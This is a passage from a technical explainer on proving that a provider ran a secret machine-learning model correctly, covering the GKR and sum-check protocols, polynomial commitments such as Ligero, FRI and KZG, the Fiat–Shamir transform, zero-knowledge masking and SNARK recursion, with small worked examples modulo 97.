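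In exchange, the verifier learns only that the output could have come from the procedure, given the permitted errors. The tolerance applies to each operation, so someone has to work out how much error can accumulate in the final output. The tolerance is an absolute limit, not a percentage. In the machine-learning tests it was about one millionth, which is negligible for a value of 5 but as large as the value itself for a probability of one in a million. So far, Spain's proofs are interactive and do not hide the weights, and its constraints work only with its own proof protocol.

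*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts the tolerance on the final result instead. Its protocol is a version of GKR in which both prover and verifier compute approximately. It shows that the claimed output is close to the exact result, whatever rounding occurred during the computation. The protocol sets an inner and an outer limit on the output's error. Suppose the exact dose is 40 mg and the limits are 0.001 mg and 0.1 mg. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of 40.0005 mg, which is within the inner limit. Any prover has at most a small chance of convincing it of 40.2 mg, which is beyond the outer limit. For a dose between the limits, such as 40.05 mg, there is no guarantee either way.

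Every check has to tolerate some rounding, and a dishonest prover could use that tolerance to shrink a large error a little at each step until it disappears. Das and colleagues set the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the final check on the input, so that an output error beyond the outer limit almost certainly stays too large to pass. Deeper calculations require numbers with more digits, and the verifier has to know in advance how large the intermediate values can become. The result is theoretical and covers only calculations made up of additions and multiplications, so functions such as softmax would first have to be approximated using those operations.

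In FlashProve-Next, Song's spot-checking design, the provider publishes a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the result from the inputs the provider's software recorded, and uses the published limits to calculate how far the recorded output may differ from that result. Each check starts from recorded values, so errors from earlier steps do not build up.

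Song shows that a fixed percentage limit would not work. The sum of 1,000 and −999 is 1, but 16-bit rounding of the inputs can shift it by almost 8, so an honest result could be off by several hundred per cent. Calculating the limit from the actual inputs avoids this, and in tests on five models the system wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. The guarantee holds only if the provider's hardware and software respect the published limits, which the proof does not establish. The wide thresholds used in spot checks also still apply.

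Any tolerance on the scores gives the provider some choice over the tokens. Song estimates that at a temperature of 1, the slack in each token's weight is about 0.25% when the software computes the scores with 32 bits and 8% to 24% with 16 bits. If "40" and "60" are almost equally likely, a provider that knows the sampling key can sometimes pick whichever it prefers and still prove the reply. An integer surrogate with a fixed seed allows only one of them.

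## Proving a layered calculation with the GKR protocol

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have the full claimed matrix product. A neural network computes hundreds of these products, and most are used only as input to the next step. With 4,096 tokens, multiplying the inputs by the 5,120 by 27,648 weight matrix from Qwen2.5-32B gives a product with about 113 million entries. The GKR protocol lets the verifier check a whole chain of steps without seeing the intermediate results. The prover sends the final output and answers a short series of random challenges about each step.

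The GKR protocol uses the multilinear extension, which turns a table of numbers into a polynomial, and the sum-check protocol, which checks a long sum of a polynomial's values.

### Turning a table into a polynomial

Suppose a table has 2ᵏ entries, each labelled with k bits. Its multilinear extension is the polynomial in k variables that equals the right entry at every label and contains no variable to a power above one. Exactly one such polynomial exists. For the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let the bit x stand for the row and the bit y for the column. A tilde marks the extension:

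Ã(x, y) = 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2·(1 − x)y + 3·x(1 − y) + 4·xy = 1 + 2x + y

If x and y are bits, one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the formula returns the matching entry. The formula also has a value at points that don't label an entry. For example, Ã(2, 3) = 8.

These extra points make errors easy to find. Two tables that differ in a single entry have extensions that differ almost everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The extension of a table with about a million entries has 20 variables, so an altered copy gives the same value at a random point with probability at most 20/|F|. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (Thaler, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) compares this to an error-correcting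 code, which spreads every symbol of a message over the whole transmission.

Evaluating the extension at one point takes a single pass over the table. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes two methods for a table of n entries. One takes time proportional to n log n and stores only a few numbers, and the other takes time proportional to n but needs a second table of the same size.

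### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol in 1990. Suppose a polynomial g has v variables, and the prover claims that its values over all 2ᵛ combinations of zeros and ones add up to H. With 20 variables, a verifier working alone would have to add about a million values. The protocol takes 20 short rounds instead:

1. The prover sends g₁(X), which is the sum with the first variable left open as X. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and draws a random number r₁.
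2. The first variable is now fixed at r₁. The prover sends g₂(X), the sum with the second variable left open. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and draws r₂.
3. They treat the other variables in the same way. After the last round, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) itself and compares it with the value that the prover's last polynomial gives at rᵥ.

If H is wrong, the correct g₁ does not add up to it, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Its value at r₁ is also wrong unless r₁ is one of the few points where the two polynomials agree, so the prover usually starts the second round with a new false claim. This continues until the last round, when the verifier computes the true value and finds the mismatch. If g has degree at most d in each variable, a false total survives all v rounds with probability at most vd/|F|.

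The verifier does very little work in each round, but at the end it must be able to evaluate g at one random point. Much of GKR's design serves to make this evaluation possible.

### A matrix product modulo 97

Take the same matrices as in the example of Freivalds' check, so that B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The other two extensions are B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. Thaler's protocol for matrix products uses the fact that

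C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y)

for all x and y. When x and y are bits, this is the usual rule for multiplying a row by a column. Both sides are multilinear in x and y, and only one multilinear polynomial fits the four entries of C, so the two sides agree at every other point too.

The prover sends C. The verifier draws the random point (2, 3) and computes C̃(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. The prover now has to show that the right-hand side also equals 3. That side is a sum over one bit, so the sum-check protocol takes a single round.

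The prover sends g(X) = Ã(2, X)·B̃(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X). It can send this polynomial as the values 40, 60 and 84 at X = 0, 1 and 2, because three values determine a quadratic. The verifier checks that 40 + 60 = 100, or 3 modulo 97. It then draws 4 and uses the prover's polynomial to compute g(4) = 144, or 47 modulo 97. It also computes Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16 from the original matrices. Their product is also 144, so the verifier accepts.

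If the prover sends a matrix with 51 in place of 50, its extension is 19 + 24x + 3y + 5xy, which differs from the correct one by xy. At (2, 3), this extension equals 106, or 9 modulo 97, while the true value is 3. The verifier would have missed the error only if it had drawn a point with x = 0 or y = 0, which has a probability of just under 2/97.

The prover must now justify a total of 9. The honest polynomial adds up to 3, so the verifier would reject it at once. The prover's best option is a false quadratic that adds up to 9 and agrees with the honest one at two points, the most possible. One example is 46 + 9X + 5X², which matches the honest polynomial at X = 1 and X = 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 46 and 60, which add up to 106, or 9 modulo 97. The verifier draws 4, where the false polynomial gives 162, or 65 modulo 97. The correct value, computed from the matrices, is 47, so the verifier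 rejects. The prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had drawn 1 or 2, which has a probability of 2/97. Over both steps, the error goes undetected with a probability of at most 4/97, or about 4%.

For n × n matrices, the same calculation shows that the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 4 log₂ n/|F|. With 4,096 rows and columns and a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound is about 2 in 10¹⁷, compared with 2 in 10¹⁵ for Freivalds' check. Besides the product, the prover sends only 36 numbers, three in each of 12 rounds.

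The prover also does little extra work. To get Ã(2, X), it combines the two rows of A with weights 1 − 2 and 2, which gives (5, 6). Combining the columns of B with weights 1 − 3 and 3 gives (8, 10), and indeed 5·8 + 6·10 = 100. With larger matrices, each challenge merges pairs of entries and halves the tables, so the rounds together take time proportional to n². The multiplication itself takes time proportional to n³ by the schoolbook method, and the prover can use any faster algorithm.

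In Thaler's tests with 2,048 by 2,048 matrices, a simple multiplication program took 18.2 seconds using ordinary integers. Computing the prover's messages took another 0.13 seconds, and verification took 2.9 seconds. An optimized multiplication routine would have narrowed the verifier's advantage, but that advantage grows with matrix size.

### From the output back to the input

GKR applies the same approach to any calculation written as a layered arithmetic circuit. Layer 0 holds the outputs, and layer D holds the inputs. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the next layer toward the inputs.

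MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) begin with a simpler protocol that is too unreliable for deep circuits. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they give the claimed output. If they do but the output is false, at least one of the two values must also be false. The verifier guesses which one, asks for the two values behind it, and continues down to the inputs, which it knows. To catch a lie, it may have to guess correctly in every layer, and in a circuit with 20 layers the chance of that can be as low as one in a million.

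GKR removes the guessing by asking about a random point of a layer's extension, which depends on all of the layer's gates at once. Let Ṽᵢ be the extension of the table of gate values in layer i. Let addᵢ(p, a, b) equal 1 if gate p in layer i adds gates a and b from layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise, and let multᵢ do the same for multiplication. The following identity connects each layer to the next:

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ [ ãddᵢ(z, a, b)·(Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)) + m̃ultᵢ(z, a, b)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(a)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) ]

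The sum runs over all pairs of gate labels a and b in layer i + 1. If z is the label of a gate, only the term for that gate's two inputs can be nonzero, so the identity gives the gate's output in terms of those inputs. Both sides are multilinear in z, so the identity also holds at every other point.

The protocol uses it as follows:

1. The prover sends the outputs. The verifier draws a random point z and evaluates the extension of the claimed outputs there, which gives a claim about Ṽ₀(z).
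2. The two parties run the sum-check protocol on the identity. At the end, the verifier has random points a and b and must evaluate the expression inside the brackets.
3. The verifier computes the two wiring terms, ãdd and m̃ult, itself. It can't compute Ṽ₁(a) and Ṽ₁(b) without running the circuit, so the prover states them, and the verifier checks that they fit.
4. The verifier reduces these two claims about layer 1 to a single claim about one new random point.
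5. The parties repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The last claim concerns the extension of the input, which the verifier evaluates and compares.

Step 4 keeps the number of claims from doubling with every layer. The verifier draws a line through the two points, and the prover sends the polynomial that describes the layer's extension along that line. This polynomial must match the stated values at the two original points. The verifier then picks a random point on the line and carries only the value at that point into the next layer.

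To illustrate this step, suppose the calculation multiplies the matrices A and B from the last example to get C, then squares C, and the prover sends only the final result. Modulo 97, the square has rows (46, 63) and (57, 51), and its extension at (2, 3) is 78. After a sum-check round with the challenge 4, the verifier needs C̃(2, 4) and C̃(4, 3), but it has never seen C. The prover states that they are 14 and 75.

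The line through those points is (2 + 2t, 4 − t), and along it C̃ equals 14 + 69t − 8t² modulo 97. The verifier checks that this quadratic gives 14 at t = 0 and 75 at t = 1, then draws t = 5 and gets 62. Since 4 − 5 is 96 modulo 97, the new claim is that C̃(12, 96) = 62. One more sum-check, on Ã(12, X)·B̃(X, 96), checks this claim using only A and B. If either 14 or 75 had been false, the prover would have had to send a false quadratic to pass the verifier's check, and the new claim would have been false for all but at most two of the 97 values of t.

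Another way to keep the number of claims from growing, used in the MIT notes, is to carry two claims from layer to layer and use the same random challenges for both sum-checks.

### What the protocol costs and what it requires

Goldwasser and colleagues show that GKR is a proof in the strict sense, so more computing power does not help a company cheat. For a circuit with S gates and D layers, the soundness error is on the order of (D log S)/|F|. The verifier's time grows roughly in proportion to the input length plus D, but only as a power of log S.

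A circuit with about a million gates might have 20 layers, each with at most 65,536 gates. A label then has 16 bits, so each sum-check has 32 rounds with three numbers per round, and describing the line takes another 17 numbers. Over 20 layers, the prover sends about 2,300 numbers, or 18 kilobytes if each takes eight bytes. The soundness error is about 1,600/|F|, which is below 1 in 10¹⁵ for a prime near 2⁶¹. With a 31-bit prime like Sable's, it would be about 1 in 1.3 million, which is too high for serious use, so protocols over small primes draw their challenges from a larger field that contains the small one.

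The verifier saves time only if the circuit is shallow. Squaring a number a million times in succession requires a million layers with one gate each, and checking the result with GKR would take longer than doing the squaring.

The circuit also needs regular wiring, because the verifier has to evaluate ãdd and m̃ult at random points without help. In a circuit that adds up a list in pairs, gate p takes its inputs from gates 2p and 2p + 1, so a short formula describes every connection and the verifier can evaluate it quickly. If the wiring follows no pattern, the verifier has to read a description of the whole circuit, which takes about as long as running it. Formally, Goldwasser and colleagues require that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit.

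For irregular circuits, the verifier can read the wiring before it knows the input and keep a short summary. The summary works only once, because it depends on random choices that the verifier reveals during the proof, and a prover that has seen them could cheat the next time. Later systems do this preparation once for a whole batch of inputs to the same circuit.

At the end, the verifier has to evaluate the input's extension at a random point. Thaler and colleagues point out that it can choose the point in advance, compute the value while it uploads its data, and then delete its own copy. It has to keep the point secret until the protocol reaches it. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes GKR as a reduction from a claim about a circuit's output to a claim about one point of its input's extension. If the verifier can learn the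 value at that point in another trustworthy way, it doesn't have to read the input. This matters for the dosing model because its secret weights are part of the circuit's input. A commitment that lets the company prove the value at one point can replace the verifier's own evaluation.

### How the prover became fast

In the original protocol, a prover that computes its messages directly can take time proportional to S³, because it sums over every combination of one gate and two possible inputs. A layer of 65,536 gates fed by another of the same size has 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

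Almost all of those terms are zero. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler cut the prover's time to the order of S log S by using the fact that each gate contributes to only one term of each sum. In their implementation, the verifier saved time but the prover remained slow. In 2012, Thaler and colleagues moved the work to a graphics processor and made the prover 40 to 120 times faster. The prover still took 100 to 500 times as long as the calculation alone.

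In 2013, Thaler removed the logarithmic factor for circuits with regular wiring. In these circuits, a formula gives each gate's inputs from its label, so the new prover sums over the gates in one layer instead of over every possible pair of inputs. It also halves its tables after each challenge, as in the matrix example. In tests, it ran 200 to 250 times faster than the implementation by Cormode and colleagues, and took less than 10 times as long as a C++ program that evaluated the same circuit.

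That is far below the overhead of 100,000 to a million times that DeStefano and colleagues report for proof systems in general, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Thaler's baseline is a program that already works gate by gate in the finite field, which can be much slower than ordinary software for the same task. Thaler's protocol also doesn't hide anything or commit the prover to secret data.

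*Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) achieved a prover time proportional to S for every layered circuit, however irregular its wiring. The layer identity sums over pairs of labels, and a layer of 65,536 gates has about 4 billion pairs. Libra's prover avoids listing them by dealing with a first and b second. It goes through the gates once and adds each gate's contribution to a table, in the entry for that gate's first input. The table has one entry per label, and the sum-check over a needs only this table and a few others of the same size. Once the challenges have fixed a, the prover goes through the gates again to prepare the sum-check over b.

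In the Libra paper's comparison, Libra took 201 seconds to prove 511 evaluations of the hash function SHA-256, while Hyrax, an earlier system based on GKR, took 1,041 seconds. Both figures include the time spent hiding the prover's data. Verification in Libra is still fast only if the circuit has a regular structure.

Strict layering also adds work for the prover. If a gate in one layer uses a value from 30 layers earlier, the circuit has to copy that value through every layer in between. Neural networks often reuse earlier values, because each block usually adds its input to its output. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues extended the protocol to general circuits, in which a gate can take its inputs from any earlier layer, so the prover no longer has to process all the copies.

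### Why neural networks fit the protocol

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where the prover's extra work is smallest relative to the calculation. For 4,096 tokens and the weight matrix from Qwen2.5-32B, the product takes about 580 billion multiplications. The inputs, weights and outputs together have about 276 million entries, and the sum-check needs only a few operations per entry. The prover can compute the product on its usual hardware, as long as the result is exact, and use the slower finite-field arithmetic only for the proof.

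The products also form a chain, so the prover does not have to send the matrices in between. Thaler gives the example of squaring an n × n matrix k times in a row. For Freivalds' check, the prover must send every intermediate square, or about kn² numbers. With repeated sum-checks, it sends the final matrix and a number of further messages proportional to k log n. If the user wants only one entry of the result, the prover doesn't have to send any matrix. Similarly, computing a language model's reply takes billions of intermediate values, but the user wants only a few hundred tokens.

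A network also meets the other two requirements. Its wiring is regular because every row of a matrix product follows the same pattern and the model processes every token the same way. Thaler showed that when a calculation applies one small circuit to many pieces of data, the verifier needs to prepare for only one copy of the circuit, even if that copy's wiring is irregular. The network's depth is moderate because a model has a fixed number of blocks and summing thousands of products takes only about a dozen layers of additions.

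A circuit that generated text one token at a time would be much deeper, because each token depends on the ones before it. Sable avoids this by proving a single pass over the finished reply, so the circuit's depth barely grows with the reply's length.

GKR is less suited to the steps between the products. Its gates only add and multiply, so rounding, comparisons and the exponential still need the binary digits or lookup tables described earlier. These become extra inputs to the circuit, and a commitment has to cover them as well as the weights.

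### Calculations with many successive steps

GKR is poorly suited to a long search in which each step depends on the last, such as an optimizer that repeatedly improves a delivery plan. The verifier's work grows with the number of steps, even if the program uses little memory. The older IP = PSPACE protocol avoids that growth, but an honest prover may need time exponential in the program's memory. Theorists have been trying to combine a fast verifier with a prover that runs in a realistic amount of time.

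*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest result so far. It covers programs that use polynomial memory and run for up to n^O(log n) steps on an input of length n, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The prover's time is polynomial in the number of steps, and the verifier's is polynomial in n. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum covered a smaller range of running times in 2016, and Berger and colleagues extended that range in 2025 to running times whose exponent is roughly the square root of the new one.

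The basic idea is that the prover sends snapshots of the program's memory, which divide a long run into shorter ones. If a run of a million steps has a snapshot every 1,000 steps, the verifier has 1,000 short runs to check. Checking a few at random would probably miss a single false run. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover handle many long runs together, with one row of snapshots for each, and send checksums instead of the full table.

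If the prover cheats, its checksums either conflict with the true snapshots in many rows or limit the prover to one particular false table that is close to the true one. In the second case, a recursive check of the shorter runs exposes the false step. In both cases, the true snapshots differ in many rows from any table that would pass all the checks, so a small random selection of rows is enough to reveal the problem. The protocol repeats this on the selected rows and on ever shorter runs until a shallow circuit can check them, then uses GKR for the final check.

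For a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the verifier's time is polynomial in S and in 2^√(log T). If T is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, 2^√(log T) is only 64. The result does not yet help a haulage firm, because it is a theorem without an implementation, the polynomials could be large, and an optimizer that uses gigabytes of memory would make S enormous.

Practical systems usually make a deep calculation shallow by having the prover supply the program's state after every step as part of the witness. The circuit then checks all the steps in parallel. Xie and colleagues note that most computations can take this form, including ordinary programs that read and write memory. The circuit is little deeper than one for a single step, but its input includes a record of the entire run. Reading that record would cancel out all the work the verifier had saved, so the prover instead commits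 to the record and proves the one value the verifier needs at the end of GKR.

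## Making the proof short, non-interactive and private

On its own, GKR is of little use to the hospital, because the hospital would have to be online to send random challenges and then evaluate the extension of the whole input, which includes billions of weights that the company won't show it. A polynomial commitment lets the hospital check the proof without reading the weights, the Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for the hospital to send challenges, and masking keeps the prover's messages from revealing anything about the weights.

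### Committing to the weights as a polynomial

The verifier needs only one number from the weights. Suppose the circuit's input consists of two tables of equal size, the patient's data x (padded with zeros) and the weights w, and that an extra bit s tells which table an entry belongs to. The extension of the whole input is then

(1 − s)·x̃(r) + s·w̃(r)

GKR ends with a claim about this expression at one random point. The hospital can compute x̃(r) itself, so it lacks only w̃(r).

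The prover can supply that value using a polynomial commitment scheme. The prover publishes a short string that fixes the polynomial w̃, and can later prove its value at any point the verifier picks. An ordinary hash of the weight file also fixes the weights, but the verifier would need the whole file to check a value against it.

Ligero, a scheme from 2017, shows how this can work. Take the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) as the company's weights. In the earlier sum-check modulo 97, the verifier computed Ã(2, 4) = 9 from the matrix itself. With a commitment, the prover supplies the value:

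1. The company stretches each row into a longer one. It reads (1, 2) as the line 1 + t at t = 0 and t = 1, and writes down the line's values from t = 0 to t = 7, which are 1 to 8. The row (3, 4) becomes 3 to 10.
2. It hashes each of the eight columns, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, is the commitment.
3. The verifier asks for Ã(2, 4). The prover combines the two original rows with weights 1 − 2 and 2 and sends the result, (5, 6). The verifier combines these entries with weights 1 − 4 and 4, which gives 9.
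4. The verifier stretches (5, 6) into the line 5 + t and picks a random column, say t = 5. The prover reveals that column, (6, 8), with the three hashes that link it to the root. Since −6 + 2·8 = 10 = 5 + 5, the check passes.

If the prover had sent (5, 7), its line would be 5 + 2t, which meets the true line only at t = 0. Checking any of the other seven columns would reveal that the values are false, and checking more columns makes them less likely to pass. The prover might also have committed to columns that don't come from lines, so the verifier requests a random combination of the rows and checks it in the same way. A few inconsistent columns can go undetected, but they do no harm because only one set of valid rows is that close to the committed table.

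The evaluation proof is much smaller than the weights, but still large. A table of 17 billion weights could have 131,072 rows and as many columns. At four bytes per number, one column takes half a megabyte, so revealing 200 columns takes about 100 megabytes. FRI and BaseFold shrink the proof by folding. The prover treats the whole table as one long row and stretches it, then merges its entries in pairs using a random challenge, commits to the half-length result, and repeats the merging and committing until almost nothing is left. The verifier follows a few random positions through all the folds. BaseFold, which Sable uses, also runs a sum-check alongside the folding to prove the value at the chosen point.

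Polynomial commitments also help with irregular circuits, where the GKR verifier would otherwise have to read a description of all the wiring. Thaler describes a preparation step in which someone commits to the wiring polynomials once. Anyone willing to do the work can recompute that commitment. The prover then proves the wiring values the verifier needs for each new input.

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

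In GKR and in these commitment schemes, the verifier sends only random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform, published in 1986, lets the prover generate those numbers by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. The prover can then write out the whole exchange alone and send it as one message. The verifier recomputes the hashes and makes the usual checks. A regulator can do the same years later, whereas a transcript of the interactive version convinces only the verifier who chose the random numbers.

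Each challenge has to depend on the message it follows. Suppose the prover hashed only the round number, and so knew in advance that the first challenge would be 4. In the earlier example, it had to justify a false total of 9 modulo 97 when the true total was 3. It could send 85 + 31X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 are 85 and 21, which add up to 9. At X = 4 this polynomial gives 47, the same value as the honest one, so the verifier would accept. If the challenge is a hash of the polynomial, changing the polynomial also changes the challenge, so the prover cannot choose a false polynomial to match the honest one at a challenge it already knows.

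The hash should also include the statement being proved. A GKR verifier doesn't use the input until the last step. If the hash leaves the input out, a cheating prover can make up a transcript that passes every other check, then look for an input whose extension has the required value at the final point. This only requires solving a single linear equation, which is easy. The prover doesn't fully control the resulting input, which may be nonsense as a set of patient measurements. Even so, Thaler reports that this error caused critical vulnerabilities in several popular proof systems.

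Even with the right hash, a cheating prover gains an advantage because it can now test false polynomials in private. In the example modulo 97, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at two points at most. A prover that keeps trying new false polynomials will find one whose hash selects such a point after about 50 attempts. Cryptographers call this grinding. In an interactive protocol, the hospital would have seen every failed attempt.

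Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller soundness error. The GKR example with a million gates and a prime near 2⁶¹ had an error of about 2⁻⁵⁰, which is small enough for an interactive proof. Thaler cites a 2020 estimate of $45,000 for nearly 2⁶⁴ hash evaluations on graphics processors. At that rate, 2⁵⁰ evaluations cost about three dollars. The usual recommendation is that forging a proof should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2⁻¹⁰³. That includes 30 bits from a proof of work, a puzzle that takes the prover about a billion hashes. A cheat would have to solve it again for each new attempt at that step.

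The security proofs for the transform show that GKR stays sound if the hash function behaves like a truly random function. No real hash function is truly random, and cryptographers showed in 2025 that a specially designed circuit can exploit the difference.

### Hiding the weights

The prover's messages in an ordinary sum-check quickly leak the weights. In the matrix example, the prover sends g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X), where 5 + X comes from A and 8 + 2X from B. If A holds the company's weights and B is the hospital's own data, the hospital can divide by 8 + 2X to get 5 + X. That gives it two linear equations in the four weights, and a second run with another random point provides the other two.

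To prevent this, the prover adds random noise that the verifier can account for. It picks a random polynomial p of the same degree, say 7 + 50X + 20X², commits to it and announces its total over 0 and 1, which is 7 + 77 = 84. The verifier then draws a random number, say 10, and the parties run the sum-check on g + 10p instead of g. Modulo 97, the prover sends 13 + 33X + 8X². Its total should be 3 + 10·84, or 67, and its values at 0 and 1, 13 and 54, do add up to 67. Because p is random, this polynomial gives the hospital no information about g beyond the total it already knew. The noise doesn't help a dishonest prover, because if either announced total is false, the combined total is right for at most one value of the verifier's number.

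A fully random mask for a large sum-check would have far too many coefficients. Libra, by Xie and colleagues, shows that a sum of small polynomials, one per variable, hides the messages just as well. With 40 variables and degree 2, this mask takes roughly a hundred random numbers.

At the end, the verifier needs one true value of the weights' extension, such as Ã(2, 4) = 9, which reveals a linear equation about the weights. The prover can mask this value by adding a random multiple of X(1 − X) to Ã(2, X) before the protocol starts. The added term is zero at X = 0 and X = 1, so the sum doesn't change. If the random multiplier is 30, the value at X = 4 changes from 9 to 37 modulo 97. The polynomial commitment must include the extra term. It must also hide its own data, because the row (5, 6) in the Ligero example reveals as much as the sum-check message did.

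To show that a protocol is zero-knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that has no access to the weights but produces messages with the same probabilities as the real prover's. The hospital therefore can't learn anything from a real proof that it couldn't learn from a simulated one. The guarantee doesn't cover the answer itself, so a customer who collects doses for enough patients may still learn a lot about the model.

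### What the combined proof guarantees

With all three additions, the company publishes a commitment to its weights in January. In June, it runs the model on the hospital's input and commits to the remaining witness values, such as the binary digits and lookups behind each rounding step. It then computes the masked GKR messages, using challenges derived by hashing, and proves the values of the committed polynomials at the points where GKR ends. The hospital receives one file and checks it. This is a succinct argument in Thaler's sense, meaning that the communication grows more slowly than the witness. Many cryptographers reserve "succinct" for proofs whose length grows only with a power of the logarithm of the witness size.

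GKR by itself is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the combination isn't. A 256-bit root can take 2²⁵⁶ values, and there are far more possible weight files, so many files share each root. Finding two files with the same root takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, too many for any realistic prover. Some such weakness seems unavoidable, because there is strong evidence that short proofs that are sound against an unlimited prover don't exist for general statements about a large witness.

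Shared roots can also make a true statement uninformative. Suppose the company proves that "some weight file with this root yields 60 mg". Countless files have that root, and almost certainly some of them yield 60 mg, while others yield 40 mg or 10 mg. The statement is true for practically every dose, so the hospital learns nothing from a proof of it.

The company therefore has to prove that it holds such a file. An argument of knowledge gives this stronger guarantee. It requires that, for every efficient prover that convinces the verifier reasonably often, an efficient program called the extractor can obtain a valid witness by running that prover. The extractor can rewind the prover and send it a different challenge, so it can collect several answers to the same commitment and solve for the hidden values. The hospital sees only one run, so the extractor's existence doesn't contradict zero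 knowledge.

Suppose the January file yields 40 mg, and the company produces an accepted proof for 60 mg. The extractor would recover from the proof a weight file that has the published root and yields 60 mg. That file must differ from the January one, so the company would have found two files with the same root hash, which nobody can do in practice. This is why a proof can be tied to one particular model even though the weights are secret. A proof with these properties is usually called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), or a zk-SNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

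### Choosing a family

GKR works with almost any polynomial commitment, and the choice of commitment largely determines the proof's size, what people have to trust, and whether a quantum computer could forge a proof. The three main families are based on pairings, discrete logarithms and hash functions.

The first two work in groups where it is easy to compute gᵃ from a number a, but infeasible to recover a from gᵃ, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem. Some of these groups also have a pairing, an operation that lets anyone check one multiplication between hidden numbers.

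KZG, the best-known pairing-based commitment, uses that multiplication to check a division. If f(4) = 144, then f(X) − 144 is divisible by X − 4. For f(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X², the quotient is 26 + 2X. The prover sends a commitment to the quotient, and the verifier checks that f(τ) − 144 = (τ − 4)·(26 + 2τ) at a point τ that neither party knows. The public parameters contain the powers of τ only in hidden form, as g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on.

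Somebody has to generate those parameters, and anyone who keeps τ can forge proofs of false values. In KZG, many parties can take turns re-randomizing τ, and the result is safe if at least one of them deletes its share. Groth16 is a complete proof system from 2016 that uses pairings without GKR. Its proofs are the shortest of the systems Thaler surveys, at three group elements, or about 200 bytes. However, its setup is specific to one circuit, so even a small change to the model's architecture or rounding rules requires a new setup.

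The discrete-logarithm schemes Hyrax and Bulletproofs need only random public parameters, so there is no secret to delete. Hyrax commits to each row of a table separately and lets the verifier combine the commitments, much as the Ligero verifier combines entries. Bulletproofs repeatedly halves the data to get a shorter proof, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of committed values, which rules it out for a model with 17 billion weights.

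| Scheme | Relies on | Setup | Proof size | Verifier's work | Safe against quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Pairings | Secret, one per circuit | 3 group elements | Constant, plus reading the public input | No |
| KZG (multilinear version) | Pairings | Secret, reusable | log N | log N | No |
| Hyrax | Discrete logarithms | Public | √N | √N | No |
| Bulletproofs | Discrete logarithms | Public | log N | N | No |
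| Ligero | Hash function | Public | √N | √N | Probably |
| FRI, BaseFold | Hash function | Public | log² N | log² N | Probably |

N is the number of committed values, and the entries are growth rates. All except Groth16's leave out the GKR messages. Growth rates can mislead about actual sizes, since a hash-based proof contains many hashes for every position the verifier checks. FRI also lets the designer accept a larger proof in exchange for a faster prover. By Thaler's figures, stretching the data by a factor of 2 instead of 16 makes the prover about eight times faster and the proof about four times larger.

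A quantum computer could forge proofs in the first two families by solving the discrete logarithm problem. This matters little to a hospital that checks a proof today and acts on it, but more to an archive, where someone checking a Groth16 proof decades from now would also need evidence that it was made before such computers existed.

On a blockchain, every computer in the network may have to store and check the proof, so getting it down to a few hundred bytes justifies a trusted setup, and Groth16 or KZG is the natural choice. An auditor can download a large file but has good reason to avoid a trusted setup that the audited company might have influenced. A hash-based proof suits an auditor because it needs no trusted setup, and Solberg presents Sable, whose proofs exceed 100 megabytes, as a tool for auditors. A user with a laptop can check such a proof but won't want to download one with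 every reply, so they need a smaller proof, and would probably also prefer one without a trusted setup.

### Shrinking a proof by proving that it was checked

Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can also prove that the check was done correctly. With recursion, the company makes a large proof quickly and keeps it. It then turns the verifier's program into equations and makes a second proof that it holds a large proof which this verifier accepts. The hospital receives only the second proof.

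Suppose checking a proof takes a circuit with about the square root of the number of gates in the original. If the original circuit has a trillion gates, the checking circuit has about a million. The prover can then prove that this check passes, and checking the second proof takes about a thousand gates. The second proof adds little to the prover's work because its circuit is so much smaller than the original. Repeating the step stops helping once the verifier's circuit no longer shrinks.

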